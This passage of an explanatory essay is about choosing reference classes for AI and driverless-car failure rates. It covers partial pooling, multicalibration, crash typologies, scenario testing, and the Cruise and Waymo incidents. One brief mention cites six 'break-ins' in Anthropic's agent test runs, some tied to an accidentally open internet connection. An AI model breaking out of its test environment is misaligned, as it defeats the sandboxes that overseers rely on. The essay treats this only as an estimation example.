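A developer doesn't have to choose between the migrations' own rate and the rate for all runs. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two, and gives the class's own rate more weight as its data accumulate. *Random Effects ANOVA*, a set of lecture notes, gives the formula for an example about radon levels in the counties of Minnesota:

$$\hat{\mu}_j \approx \frac{\dfrac{n_j}{\sigma^2}\,\bar{y}_j + \dfrac{1}{\tau^2}\,\bar{y}}{\dfrac{n_j}{\sigma^2} + \dfrac{1}{\tau^2}}$$

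For the agent, $n_j$ is the number of migrations, $\bar{y}_j$ is their observed failure rate and $\bar{y}$ is the rate for all runs. The variance of a single run's outcome, $\sigma^2$, is about 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. The standard deviation of the true rates across kinds of task is $\tau$. Suppose it is one percentage point, so $\tau^2$ is 0.0001.

With 50 migrations and 2 failures, the class's own rate of 4% gets a weight of 50/0.0196, or about 2,550, and the overall rate of 2% gets a weight of 1/0.0001, or 10,000. The estimate is therefore

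$$\frac{2{,}550 \times 4\% + 10{,}000 \times 2\%}{12{,}550} \approx 2.4\%$$

With 200 migrations and 8 failures, the estimate would be 3.0%. If the 50 migrations had produced no failures, it would be 1.6%, which is more believable than zero.

The result depends heavily on $\tau$. If kinds of task differed by two percentage points instead of one, the estimate from 50 migrations would be 3.0% rather than 2.4%. A developer can estimate $\tau$ from how much the observed rates vary beyond what chance would produce, but this requires data on many classes. A developer can instead try a range of assumptions and report a range of answers, as *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) does. That paper also weights each kind of task by how often users need it.

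Pooling can also hide a dangerous class. Suppose the agent has attempted a new kind of task five times and failed twice. With $\tau$ at one percentage point, the formula turns an observed rate of 40% into an estimate of 2.9%. This is partly reasonable, since a class with a true rate of 2% would produce at least two failures in about one of every 260 sets of five attempts, and the developer may have hundreds of classes. But using the formula also means assuming that a class with a true rate of 40% practically never occurs. It is safer to run the new task many more times before believing either figure.

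Evaluators of AI systems have recently started to use partial pooling because their tests are expensive. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) built *HiBayES*, a software package from the UK AI Security Institute, partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, and they note that a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. In *HiBayES*, a model's low score on one reasoning benchmark lowers its estimated score on another. Someone first has to decide that both benchmarks measure reasoning, so partial pooling still requires a choice of class, in this case a class of benchmarks.

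Tests of partial pooling have been encouraging so far. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared it with three simpler methods. When the amount of data changed, partial pooling's estimates of how much reasoning helps an agent were four times as stable as those from resampling whole groups of results. The paper also found, however, that evaluators seldom use partial pooling. One exception is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which compared how novices with a language model and novices with only the internet performed on five tasks. The study fitted some statistical models that treated the tasks as unrelated and others that pooled them. It then used cross-validation, which scores each model on how well it predicts results left out of the fitting, to choose a pooled model, so the data helped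 to decide how alike the tasks are.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration, which Ursula Hébert-Johnson and three other computer scientists introduced in 2018, avoids choosing one class. It requires a model that gives every case its own probability to have an average prediction that matches the observed frequency within each class of a large collection.

Roth and Tolbert define the requirement for a single class first. Let $f(e)$ be the probability that the model gives to case $e$, and let $F(e)$ be 1 if the case turns out to be a failure and 0 if it doesn't. The model is $\epsilon$-consistent with a class $S$ if

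$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[f(e) \mid e \in S] - \mathbb{E}[F(e) \mid e \in S]\,\bigr| \le \epsilon$$

where $\mathbb{E}[\,\cdot \mid e \in S]$ is the average over the class. If the model gives migrations an average failure probability of 3% and 4% of them fail, it is consistent with that class to within one percentage point. A model is multicalibrated if it is consistent with every class in the collection at once.

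The classes may overlap, so this works even when neither class is narrower than the other. A model for Venn's patients could predict an average risk of harm from Madeira of 90% for Englishmen and 10% for consumptives, and both averages would be right. If the collection also included consumptive Englishmen, the model would have to match their rate too, which would require data on them.

A developer can repair a model that fails the test. Suppose its predictions average 5% in a class that contains a tenth of all runs, but 15% of those runs fail. Raising every prediction in the class by ten points corrects the average. It also reduces the model's Brier score, which is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, by 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001. A repair may make the average wrong in an overlapping class, which then needs its own repair. But every repair lowers the Brier score, which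 can't fall below zero, so the process must end. The process requires only slightly more data when the collection contains many more classes, but much more when the rarest class becomes rarer.

### Learning from two models that disagree

Two models could both be consistent with every class anyone has thought to check and still make very different predictions. Roth and Tolbert argue that the models can't keep disagreeing on a large share of cases, because the cases where they disagree form a new class to check.

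Suppose two models' predicted failure probabilities differ by more than ten percentage points on 20% of an agent's runs. The developer divides those runs into the ones where the first model gives the higher probability and the ones where the second does. At least one of these groups contains 10% or more of all runs, and the models' average predictions for that group are more than ten points apart. The group has only one actual failure rate, so at least one model's average must be off by more than five points. The developer compares both averages with the actual rate, corrects the model that is wrong, and looks for disagreement again.

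Each round lowers the Brier score of at least one model, so the process ends with two models that seldom disagree by much. Neither is less accurate than it was at the start. In work with Scott Weinstein, Roth and Tolbert had shown that the number of cases this requires grows roughly in line with

$$\frac{\sqrt{E}\,\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^{3.5}}$$

where $E$ is an upper limit on the models' initial Brier scores, $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the procedure fails, and $\epsilon$ is both the largest difference that counts as agreement and the share of cases on which the models may still disagree. For Brier scores of up to 0.1 and agreement to within five points on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence, this comes to about 34,000 cases. The number does not depend on how much information the developer records about each case.

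Roth and Tolbert concede that their method does not settle any single case. They illustrate the difficulty with a rodeo where only 10 of the 1,000 attendees paid. Ten attendees were former Boy Scouts, of whom nine paid, and three were Canadians, of whom two paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he did not pay is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether he is classed as an attendee, a former scout or a Canadian. (These numbers actually imply that Alfred paid, because otherwise nine other scouts and two other Canadians would have paid, making eleven. Changing the total to eleven payers fixes the example.) A class that contains only Alfred is too small for the method to check, so two models that pass every test could still give completely different probabilities for him.

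### Predicting a language model's errors

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, applied multicalibration to estimates of whether a language model's answer is correct. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer questions from four benchmarks and estimate the chance that each answer was right. They then corrected the estimates for classes based on question topic.

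Among computer-security questions with a corrected estimate between 70% and 80%, the average estimate was 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were right. When the reasoning that the model wrote before answering had treated more than one answer as plausible, only 50.0% of the answers were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The estimates were therefore too high for the first group and too low for the second, but grouping the questions by topic alone hid this because the errors cancelled out in the average. The class contained fewer than a hundred answers, but the same approach also worked on a larger scale, where adding classes based on the written reasoning reduced the Brier score by between 4.5% and 15.0% on the four benchmarks.

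These corrections depend on new questions resembling the old ones. Qwen3-8B answered 83% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, but only 21% on PopQA, which asks for short factual answers. When Fedorova and colleagues corrected the estimates by topic on PopQA and applied the same corrections to MMLU, the Brier score was 0.432, worse than the 0.233 without correction. Topic corrections helped in nine of the twelve pairings of one benchmark with another, and the three in which they did harm all paired PopQA with a multiple-choice benchmark. A developer whose users start giving an agent new kinds of work might not know whether the corrections will help or do harm.

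Fedorova and colleagues also tried to predict which responses human reviewers had labelled unsafe, using 15,461 examples. Adding classes based on reasoning reduced the Brier score from 0.107 to 0.102. But in the version with the lowest score, the calibration error in the worst topic rose from 0.068 to 0.106. The margins of error are wide, so the rise may be due to chance, but a better average score does not guarantee better calibration in the class that matters most.

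### Failures with few or no examples

Severe failures of AI systems are less common than wrong answers on a benchmark, and there is no answer key for identifying them. Anthropic's 141,006 test runs contained six break-ins. Even if the runs were independent, six events would be consistent with a long-run average of about two to thirteen in that many runs. Dividing the six among several classes would leave very few in each class to compare.

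Roth and Tolbert's guarantee is also weak for rare failures. With a tolerance of five percentage points, a model that predicts a zero chance of failure for every run satisfies it in any class where up to 5% of runs fail. If a developer reduced the tolerance to 1 in 10,000 for an agent that fails about that often, the formula's worst-case bound would be roughly three trillion labelled cases. The number actually needed may be far smaller, but it would have to be millions of times smaller for Anthropic's test runs to be enough.

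If a kind of failure has never happened, its observed rate is zero in every class. Akaike's criterion then gives no reason to split any class, and pooling only averages zeros. Before the first break-in, these methods would have given Anthropic the same observed rate for exercises with an accidentally open internet connection and for exercises without one.

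## How driving scenarios are sorted for testing

Road-safety researchers have far more failures to sort than AI developers do. In 2004, police in the United States reported about 5,942,000 crashes involving at least one light vehicle, such as a car, van or small pickup truck. In *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research*, Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa (2007) sorted these crashes into 37 scenarios for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to help researchers decide which kinds to work on first. Even the smallest scenario had about 13,000 crashes, so small samples were much less of a problem. The priorities still depended on what the researchers counted and how they divided the crashes into scenarios.

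### Putting each crash in one class

Each scenario describes how the vehicles were moving and the event that made the crash imminent. One crash can fit several scenarios. For example, a driver who goes too fast may lose control and then leave the road, hit the car in front or sideswipe a car in the next lane. Najm and colleagues put 46 candidate scenarios in a fixed order and assigned each crash to the first one it matched. Loss of control came near the top, so all three of these crashes count as loss of control.

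They chose this order because a device that detects excessive speed or an imminent skid could help in all three cases. This is similar to grouping AI failures by the mitigation they share. The order also assigns each crash to exactly one scenario, which prevents double counting. Two safety devices that each prevent 10% of crashes will together prevent about 20% if they act on different crashes, but only 10% if they act on the same ones.

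A different order would have given different counts. Of the 529,000 crashes in the larger control-loss class, 471,000 involved only one vehicle. An analyst who sorted crashes by outcome would have counted many of these as cars leaving the road.

General Motors had built an earlier typology differently. It started with 100 scenarios that each represented about 1% of the whole crash problem, then combined similar ones to leave 44. Ranking the original 100 by size would have revealed little, because the company had made them roughly equal. Some were very specific, such as one in which a man driving home on a two-lane country road after dark in November hits a deer. The nearest class in the 2007 typology covers 305,000 crashes in which a vehicle hit an animal without first making a maneuver such as a turn or lane change. General Motors also added a class for crashes that might not have happened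 without a new safety technology, although records of past crashes could contain few examples.

### Ranking by frequency and by harm

Najm and colleagues ranked the scenarios by number of crashes, economic cost and functional years lost. Functional years lost are the years of life lost to deaths plus the years of normal functioning lost to injuries.

| Scenario | Crashes | Rank by crashes | Rank by cost | Rank by years lost |
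|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle stopped | 975,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Control loss without prior vehicle action | 529,000 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Lead vehicle decelerating | 428,000 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Animal crash without prior maneuver | 305,000 | 7 | 16 | 24 |
| Oncoming vehicles, no prior maneuver | 124,000 | 15 | 7 | 4 |
| Pedestrian crash without prior maneuver | 39,000 | 27 | 12 | 6 |

The rankings differ because the measures give different weights to injuries. A count of crashes gives a dented bumper and a death the same weight. In functional years, a death counts as 42.7 and a minor injury as 0.07, so one death equals about 610 minor injuries. In economic cost, a death equals only about 93 minor injuries and slightly less than one critical injury, because the figures include medical bills and lost work but not grief or the loss of life itself.

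On average, about a quarter of a functional year is lost per crash into a stopped vehicle, compared with 0.9 years in the control-loss class and 3.7 in the pedestrian class. The pedestrian class makes up 2.2% of single-vehicle crashes but 12.6% of the functional years lost in them. A test programme that divided its time by crash frequency would therefore give very little to the pedestrian class.

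*Residual Crashes and Injured Occupants with Lane Departure Prevention Systems* (Riexinger, 2021) compares the number of deaths in each kind of crash with the number of vehicle occupants involved. Road departures, control loss, head-on crashes, and crashes with pedestrians or cyclists stand out by this measure, but rear-end crashes, the most common kind in the 2007 data, do not. *An Examination of Crash Scenarios* (Lukianov) develops weightings for the three measures in the 2007 report and ranks six safety technologies. A combined score is convenient, but it depends on the weights chosen.

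### Ranking again after merging classes

The 2007 typology divides crashes with a lead vehicle into four classes, by whether that vehicle was stopped, slowing, moving at a lower constant speed or accelerating. It divides control-loss crashes into two, by whether the vehicle had just done something such as braking or turning. With these classes separate, control loss without prior action has the highest economic cost, at 13.2% of the total, just ahead of "lead vehicle stopped" at 12.8%. If we merge the classes within each group, lead-vehicle crashes cost more than control-loss crashes, at 21.7% against 14.8%. Control loss still accounts for more years lost, at 19.0% against 15.3%.

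Other classes can be merged as well.

| Merged group | Share of crashes | Share of cost | Share of years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four lead-vehicle classes | 27.5% | 21.7% | 15.3% |
| Seven classes of crossing or turning at junctions | 24.3% | 28.2% | 25.8% |
| Two control-loss classes | 10.6% | 14.8% | 19.0% |
| Two control-loss and three road-departure classes | 18.5% | 23.6% | 30.2% |

Junction crashes now have the highest cost, although no single junction class was in the top three on that measure. They also account for the most years lost, unless we merge control loss with road departure. Someone arguing for work on any of these problems could find a reasonable grouping that puts it first.

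Government researchers have also grouped the classes in different ways. A study for the FHWA, the US highway agency, combined the largest control-loss class with the largest road-departure class when it examined rural two-lane roads. *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data* (Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues, 2019) sorted an updated list of 36 scenarios into nine groups and kept control loss and road departure separate. Each choice suits some purposes. A roadside barrier can help in either kind of crash, but electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, does little for a driver who has fallen asleep.

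Moving the boundary between two classes can also change which one is more common. In about half of the two-vehicle crashes in the "lead vehicle stopped" class, the lead vehicle had just slowed to a halt, so these crashes could almost as well be classed as "decelerating". The 2007 typology has 792,000 two-vehicle crashes with a stopped lead vehicle and 347,000 with a decelerating one. For 2003, NHTSA's *Development of Crash Imminent Test Scenarios for Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems (IVBSS)* has 364,000 with a stopped lead vehicle and 730,000 with a decelerating one. The combined totals differ by only about 4%, so the reversal is more likely to come from a change in how analysts coded the crashes than from a change in how people drove.

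NHTSA used the 2003 counts to recommend tests for systems that warn drivers of an impending crash. It chose the most common scenarios and set them in typical conditions. All four basic rear-end tests take place in daylight and clear weather on a straight, level road, so a system could pass them even if it can't detect a stopped car in the dark.

### What crash records leave out

The percentages in these tables are shares of crashes, so finding the chance of crashing in a particular situation also requires a measure of exposure. Drivers aged 24 or younger made up 30% of the light-vehicle drivers in the 2004 crashes, while an earlier survey found that young drivers covered about 12% of the distance driven. Najm and colleagues suggest from this that young drivers crash unusually often, though they warn that the comparison is simple. The typology has no similar figure for how often drivers come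 up behind a stopped vehicle and brake in time.

The records also omit crashes that nobody reported to the police. A later NHTSA survey estimated that these make up about 30% of all crashes and that most of them only damage property. Omitting them probably affects the ranking by frequency more than the ranking by years lost.

Finally, almost all the crashes happened to human drivers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, describes the 37 scenarios as a starting point for its testing. That seems the right way to use them, since driverless cars don't get drunk or fall asleep, and they fail in other ways that people rarely do.

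### Functional, logical and concrete scenarios

Testing "lead vehicle stopped" requires choosing a speed and a distance, so engineers describe scenarios at three levels, set out in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018). A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a car cuts in ahead on a motorway". A logical scenario gives a range for each parameter, such as a speed of 80 to 130 km/h and a gap of 5 to 50 metres. A concrete scenario gives each parameter a single value, such as 110 km/h and 15 metres.

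Only concrete scenarios can be run. To turn one into a test case, engineers add pass and fail criteria, as *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) explains. They do not specify the behavior of the car under test, since that is what they want to find out.

A logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many concrete ones. If engineers allow ten values for each of six parameters, they get a million concrete scenarios. With twenty values each, they get 64 million, and the average concrete scenario becomes 64 times rarer even though traffic has not changed. If the values are precise enough, no crash exactly matches an earlier one. The same crash may be an ordinary cut-in at the functional level, so anyone who calls a crash rare also has to state the level of description.

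Engineers can also start from recorded driving and assign each event to a logical scenario. In *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021), an event belongs to a logical scenario if its parameter values fit the scenario's ranges, and engineers can create a new logical scenario for an event that fits none. They could also widen an existing range to include the event, which would make the event look familiar and the catalogue look more complete than if they had added a scenario.

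*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) separates concrete scenarios that specify trajectories from those that specify only attributes, because people had confused the two. Two companies that each report 10,000 concrete scenarios may therefore have counted different things.

### The operational design domain

A vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions, including road types, speeds and weather, in which its makers intend it to drive itself. One concept in Yanagisawa, Najm and Rau's *Preliminary Estimates of Target Crash Populations for Concept Automated Vehicle Functions* (2017) is a shuttle that keeps to designated city streets and may be limited to 40 km/h. To estimate which past crashes such a vehicle could address, the paper matches the shuttle's abilities to each crash's location, pre-crash scenario, driving conditions, speed and driver condition. This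 method is more careful than a popular estimate that automation could address the 93% of crashes in which human error was the critical reason.

The domain also limits which driving counts in the denominator of a failure rate. A shuttle's developer can reasonably exclude motorways, but a developer that removed heavy rain from the domain after a crash in heavy rain would be choosing the reference class after seeing the result.

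Developers describe the domain in words and then in parameters. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) identifies mismatches between the two as a major source of gaps in specifications. Suppose a developer says that a car can drive in "light rain" but generates tests only for rain of up to two millimetres an hour. Passengers may take the car out in slightly heavier rain that they would still call light, and no test will have covered it.

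### Categories and tags in the ISO standards

Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover how to organise scenarios. ISO 34502, from 2022, starts from the driving task. Engineers consider what could go wrong when a car perceives its surroundings (glare, for example), responds to other traffic (a sudden cut-in) and controls its own motion (an icy surface), and they build scenarios for each. Unlike a crash typology, this approach can produce a scenario that has never caused a recorded crash, as long as someone thinks of it.

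ISO 34504, from 2024, sorts scenarios with tags. One scenario can carry the tags "motorway", "rain" and "cut-in", so an engineer can retrieve it under any of them. Tagged classes overlap, so their shares don't add up to 100%. A test set can include many scenarios with rain and many with cut-ins but none with both. Thirty tags give 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and the dangerous case may be one of these combinations.

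### Measures of coverage

Coverage is the share of a list of scenarios that a set of tests includes. It depends on which scenarios are listed and how much weight each one gets. Suppose one developer tests only the five most common of the 36 named scenarios in the 2007 typology, and another tests only the twenty least common.

| Scenarios tested | Share of scenarios | Share of crashes | Share of years lost |
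|---|---|---|---|
| Five most common | 14% | 45% | 44% |
| Twenty least common | 56% | 14% | 18% |

By counting scenarios, the second developer could claim four times as much coverage as the first while testing for less than a third as many crashes. Merging scenarios into broader groups can raise the claimed coverage further. Swanson and colleagues sort 36 scenarios into nine groups, so one test per group would cover every group but at most a quarter of the scenarios.

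Coverage can also mean the share of crashes that fit a catalogue's scenarios. The named scenarios in the 2007 typology account for 99.4% of the crashes. The nine groups from 2019 account for 94% of fatal crashes and 89% of all police-reported ones. Broad classes make a high figure easy to reach, and the figure doesn't measure how well any car handles the scenarios.

Within a logical scenario, testers can divide each parameter's range into intervals and count the combinations they have tried. Six parameters with ten intervals each give a million combinations, of which 10,000 tests cover at most 1%. Testers often settle for covering every pair of values instead, which takes about 120 well-chosen tests. A developer who ran those tests could accurately report either 100% coverage of pairs or about 0.01% coverage of full combinations.

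Counting combinations also leaves out how often each one occurs on the road, which testers need to know to estimate overall reliability. A measure based on a catalogue also can't cover scenarios missing from the catalogue, and those may matter a great deal if dangerous events have a heavy tail.

### The curse of rarity

Dangerous events are so rare, and driving involves so many variables, that most driving data contain hardly any information about those events. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, call this the curse of rarity and argue that it, rather than the shape of the tail, is the essential difficulty. The problem gets worse as cars improve, because safer cars produce fewer dangerous events to learn from.

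Their argument concerns how a neural network learns. Each training example suggests a small change to the network's parameters, and the training program averages the suggestions. Suppose that only a fraction $\rho$ of the examples are safety-critical and that the suggestions from ordinary driving cancel out on average. They still vary from one batch to the next, and this noise can drown out the few useful examples. Liu and Feng compare the usual average with one that sets every suggestion from ordinary driving to zero. Both are correct on average, but their variances differ:

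$$\text{variance using all examples} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho} \times \text{variance using only critical examples}$$

If one example in a million is critical, the usual average has at least a million times the variance. The proof also assumes that the typical size of a suggestion is the same for critical and ordinary examples, which Liu and Feng expect to be roughly true early in training.

One remedy is to train only on critical examples, which requires deciding which examples are critical. Liu and Feng explain in a 2022 draft that crashes alone are not enough, because the network also has to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing. A recording that ends in a crash may also begin with ordinary driving that should be left out.

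Rarer events also take more driving to test. The 2022 draft gives the crash rate of average US drivers as about 1.9 per million miles, and the rate of fatal events as about one per 100 million. By the rule of three, a driverless car would need to drive roughly 1.6 million miles without a crash to show that it crashes no more often than people do, and 300 million miles without a fatal event to show the same for fatal events. The developer might have to start again after each major software change.

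### Accelerated testing

Testers can save most of this driving by making dangerous events more common in simulation and correcting for it afterwards, a method called importance sampling. Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in 1 of every 100,000 encounters with other cars, and the car under test crashes in 1% of them. This kind of crash then happens once in 10 million encounters. If the simulator stages the cut-in in half of its runs, 1 run in 200 ends in a crash. The tester multiplies that rate by the real frequency of the cut-in divided by its simulated frequency:

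$$\frac{1}{200} \times \frac{1/100{,}000}{1/2} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

About 10,000 simulated runs would produce 50 crashes, as many as 500 million ordinary encounters.

The correction relies on knowing how common the cut-in really is. If it happens in 1 of every 10,000 encounters but the correction uses 1 in 100,000, the estimated crash rate is ten times too low. A type of event that the simulator never generates adds nothing to the estimate, however dangerous it is.

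Importance sampling also works badly when there are many variables, because each needs its own correction and the corrections multiply. If 50 variables each have a correction of either 2 or ½, the combined correction for a run can range from $2^{-50}$ to $2^{50}$, so a few runs may determine the result. Liu and Feng conclude that many existing methods can handle only short stretches of driving with few moving objects.

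Another method, importance splitting, breaks a rare event into stages. The simulator copies the runs that come close to a collision, lets the copies continue separately, and copies the ones that come closer still. If there are six stages and one in ten of the runs that reach each stage passes it, the event has a probability of one in a million, but testers only have to estimate probabilities of about one in ten. Testers also have to choose good stages, which is hard in complicated traffic.

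Liu and Feng developed another method, dense deep reinforcement learning, which trains the simulated cars around the test car to drive dangerously, using only data from safety-critical moments. They report that this greatly reduces the variance in training. They also suggest building cars that reason better about unfamiliar situations, since people learn to drive in under a hundred hours. Another of their suggestions is to build cars that avoid dangerous situations. Such defensive driving would reduce harm even from events that nobody had listed.

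### Scenarios in regulation

*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* reports that a manufacturer derived logical scenarios from UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) contains matching concrete scenarios extracted from recorded motorway traffic.

On June 24, 2026, the UN adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Manufacturers must test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and present a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. Simulators and other test environments must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). This matters for accelerated testing, where an unrealistic simulator could give a precise but wrong crash rate.

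In March, Japan's representative told the UN forum that the draft rules relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after deployment than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Manufacturers therefore probably have more freedom to choose scenarios than under a fixed list of tests, and officials have to judge whether the choice is reasonable. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* describes requirements for nominal, critical and failure situations, which are very broad classes.

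More detailed requirements may follow. China is preparing mandatory national standards for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions, both those that may ask a driver to take over and those that need no driver, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The UN working group is planning a second phase of work for 2026 to 2028.

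## How driverless-car failures are counted

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi, owned by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise's chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event", and the company later estimated how often such an event would happen. The estimate depends on which incidents are counted as the same kind of event.

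### What the Cruise car did

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs the sequence from two reports that Cruise commissioned. Almost five seconds before the taxi hit the woman, it had predicted paths for her and the other car that were consistent with a collision between them, but its software did not consider that possibility. She entered the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the impact. Braking at that moment would have prevented the impact. The taxi sent the command to brake about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

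After a collision, one part of Cruise's software determined whether the car should stay where it was or pull out of traffic. It misclassified this impact as a side collision and selected pulling over. The taxi stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then moved off and reached 7.7 mph, although a camera on its left side showed the woman's lower legs throughout. It stopped only because a wheel slipping against her legs triggered a fault mode. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

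California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere. On November 2 it recalled the software in 950 cars.

### What Cruise's estimate counted

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with NHTSA, estimates that "a collision with a risk of serious injury" could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles because of this fault. Cruise had driven about half the lower figure. *Federal regulators are investigating whether Cruise robotaxis are risky to pedestrians* (Laing and Welch, 2023) reports that the company cited a safety record of 5 million miles two weeks after the crash. That total is consistent with GM Authority's *GM’s Cruise Racks Up 4 Million Driverless Miles*, which reported that summer that the fleet was adding over a million driverless miles a month.

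One crash in 5 million miles is consistent with the estimate. If the true rate were one per 10 million miles, Cruise would have had a 39% chance of at least one such crash over that distance, and at one per 100 million miles, a 5% chance. But the road record gives the estimate little support, because a single crash is, on its own, consistent at 95% confidence with any rate from one per 0.9 million miles to one per 200 million.

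The wording leaves some doubt about the reference class. The filing describes the defect as pulling over when the car should stay still, and says this could happen after a collision with a pedestrian who is low on the ground in the car's path. That includes people who trip in front of the car and people knocked there by another driver. In a public statement, Cruise gave the same range for "a similar collision", which sounds narrower. The filing also calls the crash a "singular incident", and a class containing only that crash would have no rate.

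Other classes that include the crash give quite different figures.

| Class | Known cases in about 5 million miles | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong move after a collision, with a risk of serious injury | 1 | One per 10–100 million miles (Cruise's estimate) |
| Wrong move after any collision | Not published | Unknown, but at least as high |
| Any crash that injures someone | At least 3 | At least one per 1.7 million miles |
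| Car encroaches on a pedestrian | At least 4 | At least one per 1.25 million miles |

The last row is the class NHTSA used when it opened an investigation two weeks after the crash. A pedestrian was injured in two of its four cases, and the agency found the other two in videos on social media, so there may have been more. The injury row adds a passenger hurt when a Cruise car and a fire truck collided in August. In that row, the dragging counts the same as a 1.4 mph bump that left someone with a sore knee.

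"Wrong move after any collision" is probably the most useful class for an engineer, because a car that misclassifies a bump from a shopping trolley has the same fault as one that misclassifies a collision with a person. If there were nine harmless errors for every dangerous one, the fault would appear once every 1 million to 10 million miles, and Cruise could have expected to see it before anyone was hurt. A rate per collision would be even more informative, because a car that seldom crashes could have a low rate per mile even if it made the wrong move after every collision.

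Cruise says little about how it reached its estimate. It reviewed past driving data and ran "extensive simulation tests" of comparable circumstances, which took about three weeks because those circumstances were so rare. The filing does not give the number of simulations, the number of comparable cases in the driving data or the rule for calling a case comparable. Cruise also does not explain in it whether the tenfold range is a confidence interval or an engineer's judgement, or whether the October crash counted towards the estimate. Without the rule for comparable cases, nobody outside Cruise can tell whether a slightly wider reference class would have changed the estimate slightly or tenfold.

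Even on Cruise's figures, such a collision could be rare per mile but not per year. At a million miles a month, the fleet would have had one every ten months to eight years. At the two million miles a week that Waymo's cars were driving in late 2025, it would have had one every five weeks to a year.

### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for one and then drove around it while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation based on a single media report of the incident (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). It reasoned that Waymo had driven over 100 million miles, so similar incidents had probably already happened.

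Topka (2025), writing to Waymo on NHTSA's behalf in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, said that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo vehicles illegally passing its school buses by late November. The district could count them because it had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News. Atlanta's schools recorded six cases. A city without bus cameras might have recorded none, no matter how its taxis behaved.

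Waymo's engineers traced the behavior to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive it on to clear a path. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) links 12 traffic citations and no collisions to this cause. The company updated its cars between November 5 and 17, and in December it filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo declined Austin's request to suspend service around schools because it believed the fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

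Austin's count had reached 23 by late January 2026 (Education Week, 2026). One of the new incidents had a different cause. On January 12, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin, and it sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigator.

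The January incident is a recurrence if the failure type is "a Waymo passes a stopped school bus", but it belongs to a new type if the failure type is "the software thinks it is blocking the bus". The second description is more useful for finding a repair. But grouping failures by the repair that would prevent them means that any incident after the repair must be of another type, so the repair will always seem to have worked. Children getting off a bus are in the same danger whatever the cause, so a regulator also needs a count that ignores the cause.

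On November 6, 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether Waymo's recall had fixed its cars' school-bus violations. The review covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished the recall update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That period includes the summer holidays, and a car can illegally pass a school bus without getting a citation.

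Knowing that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo's software fix isn't enough to tell whether the fix helped. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update, while up to a year passed between the update and the new review. Suppose NHTSA had identified 50 incidents, 30 of them after the fix. The rate could then have fallen by three-quarters, from 10 a month to 2.5, even though Waymo was driving more. But if nearly all 30 came in the first two months after the fix, it may have made things worse. NHTSA has not made the total public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The relevant exposure, the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped bus, is also missing.

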